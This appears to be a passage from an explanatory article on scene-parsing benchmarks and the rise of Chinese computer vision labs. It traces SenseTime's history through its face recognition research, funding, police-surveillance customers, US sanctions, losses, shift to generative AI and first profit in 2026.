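A single 101-layer PSPNet also set records on two other benchmarks. On PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 kinds of object and a background category, it reached a mean IoU of 85.4%, against a previous best of 79.7%. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities, it reached 80.2%, against 71.8%. Both results used additional training data, from COCO for PASCAL VOC and from 20,000 roughly labelled street images for Cityscapes.

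Adelaide's network and PSPNet were again very close. Without the additional data, Adelaide's network eventually scored higher on both benchmarks (83.1% against 82.6% on VOC, and 79.4% against 78.4% on Cityscapes). With it, PSPNet led by 0.5 points on VOC and Adelaide by 0.4 on Cityscapes.

The organisers repeated the scene parsing contest in 2017, but only 11 teams entered. The winner scored 55.5%, so PSPNet's 2016 result remained the highest. The leading systems still made the kind of mistakes that had motivated PSPNet. Zhou and colleagues show that the top models failed to recognise a boat seen from an unusual angle and all missed a muddy car.

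Zhao and colleagues built their code on DeepLab, another group's public scene parsing software, and published it with their trained models. Other researchers regularly compared their own models with PSPNet. Zhang (2018) reported 55.67% on the contest's test images with a single 101-layer model, EncNet, which also uses information from the whole scene. This was slightly above PSPNet's best single model but below Adelaide's from 2016. On the validation images, *Deep Multiphase Level Set for Scene Parsing* (2019) reported a mean IoU of 46.16% with 101 layers, 1.2 points more than PSPNet with 269. Transformers, networks in which each part of an image can draw directly on every other part, have since displaced designs like PSPNet from the top of the ADE20K rankings.

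## How Chinese vision labs rose and what became of SenseTime

Most of the methods behind the two winning systems were public by 2016, but using them well still took experienced researchers and the money for a lot of computing power. In China, much of the expertise came from a laboratory at CUHK and Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Investors supplied much of the money, expecting large sales of face recognition and video analysis, often to the police.

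### Tang Xiao'ou's laboratory

Tang Xiao'ou, a computer scientist from north-eastern China with a doctorate from MIT, founded the Multimedia Laboratory at CUHK in 2001. The laboratory became widely known in 2014 for DeepID, a series of face recognition systems by Yi Sun, Xiaogang Wang and Tang.

At the time, researchers compared face recognition systems on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 6,000 pairs of news photographs. For each pair, a system decides whether both photographs show the same person. The first DeepID network learned to tell thousands of celebrities apart. The team then discarded the part that named the celebrity and kept the layer before it, whose values compactly described any face. The system got 97.45% of the pairs right, slightly more than the 97.35% of Facebook's DeepFace, published the same year.

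Its successor, DeepID2, kept the naming task and added a second penalty during training, based on the distance between the descriptions $f_i$ and $f_j$ of two photographs:

$$V(f_i,f_j)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2 & \text{same person}\\[4pt] \tfrac12\max(0,\;m-\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert)^2 & \text{different people}\end{cases}$$

The penalty applies to any distance between two photographs of the same person, but to photographs of different people only if they are closer than the margin $m$. With a margin of 1 and a distance of 0.4, the penalty is 0.08 for the same person and 0.18 for different people. Training therefore pulled together photographs of one person taken in different light or from different angles. Accuracy rose to 99.15%, reducing errors from about 153 to 51 in 6,000 pairs.

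People score 97.53% on the same pairs when they see only the cropped face, so DeepID2 did better than people on that version of the test. But people score 99.20% when they see the whole photograph, including hair and background. Posed news pictures are also much easier to match than street-camera footage.

Tang and his colleagues quickly turned this work into a business. According to *History and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of the prospectus for SenseTime's stock market listing, the company was incorporated on 15 October 2014 and grew under Tang, Wang, Xu Li and Xu Bing. Wang was later on both winning teams in 2016 and is still an executive director. The chapter's milestones include a 2015 ImageNet win in video detection but not the 2016 contest.

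### Microsoft Research Asia as a training ground

Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in 1998, and Tang worked there from 2005 to 2008. In 2009, a paper by Tang, his doctoral student Kaiming He and the Microsoft researcher Jian Sun won the best paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Kaiming He joined the Beijing laboratory after his doctorate and became the first author of the ResNet paper.

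The four researchers who developed ResNet soon left the Microsoft laboratory. Kaiming He went to Facebook in the United States, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a Beijing face recognition company founded in 2011 by three Tsinghua University graduates. One of them, Yin Qi, had interned at the Microsoft laboratory.

Megvii won the COCO detection contest in 2017 with an average precision (AP) of 52.5%, against 41.3% for Google's winning entry a year earlier. Sun and Zhang helped develop its detector, MegDet. The team trained on 256 images at a time, spread over up to 128 graphics processors, which cut training from 33 hours to 4. Training on such large batches required sharing batch normalisation statistics between processors, a technique that had also helped PSPNet. Megvii therefore had the expertise to train a network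 across many machines and the money to buy them.

This result is better evidence of Chinese strength than the ImageNet rankings, because Microsoft and Facebook competed. Another team from CUHK, SenseTime and Peking University came second in detection and won the contest for outlining individual objects.

These careers show that an American company trained, or at least employed, several people who later strengthened its Chinese competitors. We cannot tell from them how much later Chinese laboratories would have caught up without the company, since Tang had trained at American universities and anyone who read the ResNet paper could use its method.

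### Police and surveillance customers

Two of the strongest rivals to the CUHK and SenseTime teams in 2016 were close to the Chinese state. Hikvision, whose largest shareholder is a state-owned electronics group, sold the cameras that cities and police forces were installing. Trimps-Soushen came from a research institute of the police ministry. SenseTime sold to the same market. According to its prospectus, SenseFoundry, its system for cities, was used in 11 cities with populations over 10 million. KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions* describes the company's face recognition as widely used in China's surveillance network.

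Police contracts brought in money and could give a company's engineers access to far more video than a private company could collect on its own. The company could then use algorithms trained on police footage in products for shops or offices.

Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested the second effect in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). They matched Chinese facial recognition firms to their public security contracts and estimated the data each contract offered from the number of surveillance cameras available to the police agency. They then compared the firms' software output before and after contracts with agencies that had many cameras and with agencies that had few. Firms whose contracts offered more data later developed substantially more commercial software. Since both groups had won police contracts, the money or prestige of a government customer alone can't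 easily explain the difference.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao examined almost 3 million government contracts and more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. The firms that won contracts produced about 49% more software products in the following two years than before. This is weaker evidence that the contracts caused the increase, because agencies may choose firms that are already growing. Both studies also count software products, which is a poor measure of their quality.

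CUImage's winning detection entry in 2016 used only the organisers' images and labels, so police data cannot directly explain that win. DeepID was trained on photographs of celebrities. Surveillance demand more likely helped by giving companies the prospect of large sales, which helped them hire researchers and buy processors.

Strong laboratories also do not guarantee that the rest of an economy will use their inventions. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), where "diffusion" means adoption within a country. He divided the measures in the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, into those of a country's capacity to innovate and those of its capacity to spread new technology among its firms. China's average rank was about 14th for innovation and about 47th for diffusion. Ding concludes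 that estimates based on research output exaggerate China's technological power.

The averages depend on which measures he put in each group, and they cover all technology, not just computer vision. Surveillance is probably an exception to the pattern, because a single kind of customer with a large budget adopted the technology very quickly. SenseTime's harder task was to sell as much to other customers.

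### Investors and the first funding rounds

SenseTime raised about US$5.2 billion in twelve rounds before its listing. The table shows six of them, from the prospectus.

| First agreement | Round | Raised (US$ million) | Implied valuation (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | A-1 | 11 | 206 |
| October 2016 | B-1 | 60 | 1,109 |
| December 2016 | B-2 | 335 | 1,614 |
| April 2018 | C-2 | 533 | 3,156 |
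| July 2020 | D | 1,600 | 10,099 |
| September 2020 | D+ | 703 | 13,012 |

The first investors in SenseTime's B-1 round signed on 3 October 2016, a week after ImageNet announced its results. The 2016 win may have helped, but investors rarely settle such a deal in a week, and the company already had the DeepID results and its 2015 win to show them.

Much of SenseTime's funding was foreign. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, held 14.88% of the company just before the listing, and the American firm Silver Lake held 3.05%. Two Chinese state-controlled shareholders, a national fund and a Shanghai group, held 1.39% and 1.33%. SenseTime (2018) named the Chinese internet company Alibaba as the lead investor in its US$600 million Series C round, alongside Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. Qualcomm, the runner-up in ImageNet detection in 2015, also invested through its venture arm.

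### US sanctions and the 2021 listing

In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling them certain goods and technology without a licence. Eight were companies, including SenseTime, Hikvision and Megvii, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The other 20 were government bodies, nearly all police bureaus in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most Uyghurs live. The department said SenseTime was "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2021).

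SenseTime (2019) replied that it was "deeply disappointed", obeyed the law wherever it operated and was developing a code of ethics. NBC Washington reported that the company also said it had no business in Xinjiang and was unaware of anyone using its technology there. SenseTime later told The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020) that its technology "has never been applied for any unethical practices".

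SenseTime's statement that it had no business in Xinjiang may have been accurate when made, but only because the company had recently left. In 2019 it sold its stakes in joint ventures linked to the region, according to Fortune (2021). One partner, Leon Technology, had supplied the local government with surveillance systems. The broader denial is hard to accept on the company's word, since a supplier cannot easily know everything that police do with its software. Megvii told Fortune (2019) that Xinjiang had provided about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019.

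The listing did little visible damage at first. In 2020 the Commerce Department narrowed the entry to one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, and the company told investors that the restriction had not materially harmed its business. But growth was slower than insiders had hoped. In December 2019, *China's SenseTime expects $750 million 2019 revenue despite U.S. ban* (Yang and Goh, 2019) cited sources who expected revenue of US$750 million for the year. Fortune reported revenue of nearly US$526 million for 2020, up 14%, which implies that 2019 revenue was only about US$460 million.

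On 10 December 2021, just as SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong, the U.S. Treasury imposed a second American measure, barring Americans from buying or selling the company's publicly traded securities. *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, the department's announcement, alleges that a SenseTime subsidiary developed programs to determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. It adds that the subsidiary's patent applications highlighted the ability to recognise Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. If the Treasury describes them correctly, the applications are strong evidence that the subsidiary worked on this capability and advertised it, but they do not establish whether or where police used it.

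SenseTime denied the accusations and postponed the sale. Its *Amendments to the Prospectus* excluded US investors, and the shares began trading on 30 December. The sale raised HK$5.78 billion (US$740.5 million), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime’s Shares Pop on Delayed Hong Kong Debut*. Before the postponement, nine large investors, mostly state-owned funds, had promised to buy up to US$450 million of the shares. Chinese state money therefore played a far larger part in the listing than in the earlier rounds.

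### Losses and the turn to generative AI

SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* gives the results for 2021 to 2025.

| Year | Revenue (RMB billion) | Loss (RMB billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.70 | 17.18 |
| 2022 | 3.81 | 6.09 |
| 2023 | 3.41 | 6.49 |
| 2024 | 3.77 | 4.31 |
| 2025 | 5.01 | 1.78 |

The reported loss for 2021 makes SenseTime's finances look worse than they were. Early investors held preferred shares that the company might have had to buy back, so accountants treated them as debt. As SenseTime's valuation rose, so did the debt, and the increase counted as a loss even though no cash left the company. The prospectus chapter *Risk Factors* lists this as a main cause of the early losses, along with research spending and paying staff in shares. The preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing, so the losses from 2022 onwards better reflect how the business performed. Revenue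 fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2023 while the company continued to spend heavily on research.

SenseTime launched SenseNova, its family of large generative models, in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Tang died on 15 December that year, aged 55, and the share price dropped sharply on the next trading day. Xu Li, the chief executive, is now also chairman. The company's shift to generative AI had begun before Tang's death, and generative AI grew from about a third of revenue in 2023 to 79.9% in the first half of 2026, when computer vision, the field in which the company had made its name, brought in 17.1%.

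The generative AI category includes cloud services as well as SenseTime's own models. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) says that its data centres also serve four outside developers of large models. The company is trying to depend less on American chips, and its computing platform supports processors from the Chinese suppliers Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon.

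SenseTime still draws on its experience with images when building models. SenseNova U1, released in April 2026, handles text and pictures in one network instead of connecting a separate image system to a language model. SenseTime reports that the later U1.5-Lite scored 68.3 on VBVR-Pro, a visual reasoning benchmark, compared with 56.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was about nine months old when SenseTime announced the result, so the comparison doesn't show that SenseTime has caught up with the leading laboratories.

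### The first profit

In the first half of 2026, SenseTime's revenue rose 23.4% to RMB 2.91 billion, and the company reported its first profit since the listing, RMB 617 million. Without several items that management considers separate from the main business, it had an adjusted loss of RMB 386 million.

| Step | RMB million |
|---|---|
| Reported profit | 617.3 |
| Remove unrealised investment gains | −4,446.3 |
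| Add back the part owed to partners in its funds | +3,197.6 |
| Add back pay in shares | +225.4 |
| Add back losses on a subsidiary's preferred shares | +20.1 |
| Adjusted result | −385.9 |

The investment gains came mainly from SenseTime's stakes in several AI companies that had gone public. The gains were unrealised, meaning SenseTime still owned the shares and their value could fall. Some of the gains belonged to funds that SenseTime controls but outsiders have also invested in, so it recorded the whole gain and then subtracted the outsiders' part. That left RMB 1,249 million, about twice the reported profit.

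Even the adjusted figure includes a gain of RMB 521 million from subsidiaries that became joint ventures. The gain came from revaluing the stakes SenseTime kept and removing the subsidiaries' net debts from its accounts. Without it, the loss would have been about RMB 907 million. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives a loss of about RMB 2,120 million, so the underlying business did improve a great deal. Gross profit rose by RMB 298 million and staff costs fell by RMB 321 million.

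SenseTime has also struggled to collect payment. Caixin reported in *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026) that RMB 3.26 billion, or 46.3% of the money customers owed the company, was more than three years old. That is almost as much as SenseTime's revenue for all of 2023. The unpaid sales date from before July 2023, when most of its revenue still came from computer vision.

The old debts are unlikely to cause large new losses, because SenseTime has already set aside RMB 3.28 billion against unpaid bills of all ages. Newer bills may deserve more attention, because those between six months and a year old quadrupled in six months, from RMB 310 million to RMB 1,234 million. The company's operations also used RMB 764 million in cash, more than they used a year earlier. Investors have been cautious too, buying new shares at HK$1.80 in December 2025 and HK$1.91 in April 2026, less than half the lowest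 price SenseTime had considered for its listing.

Revenue grew faster after June. SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of RMB 3.79 billion for the first nine months of the year, up 30.4%, which implies growth of about 60% in the third quarter. Gross profit rose 45.0% to RMB 1.65 billion, but the update did not include net profit.
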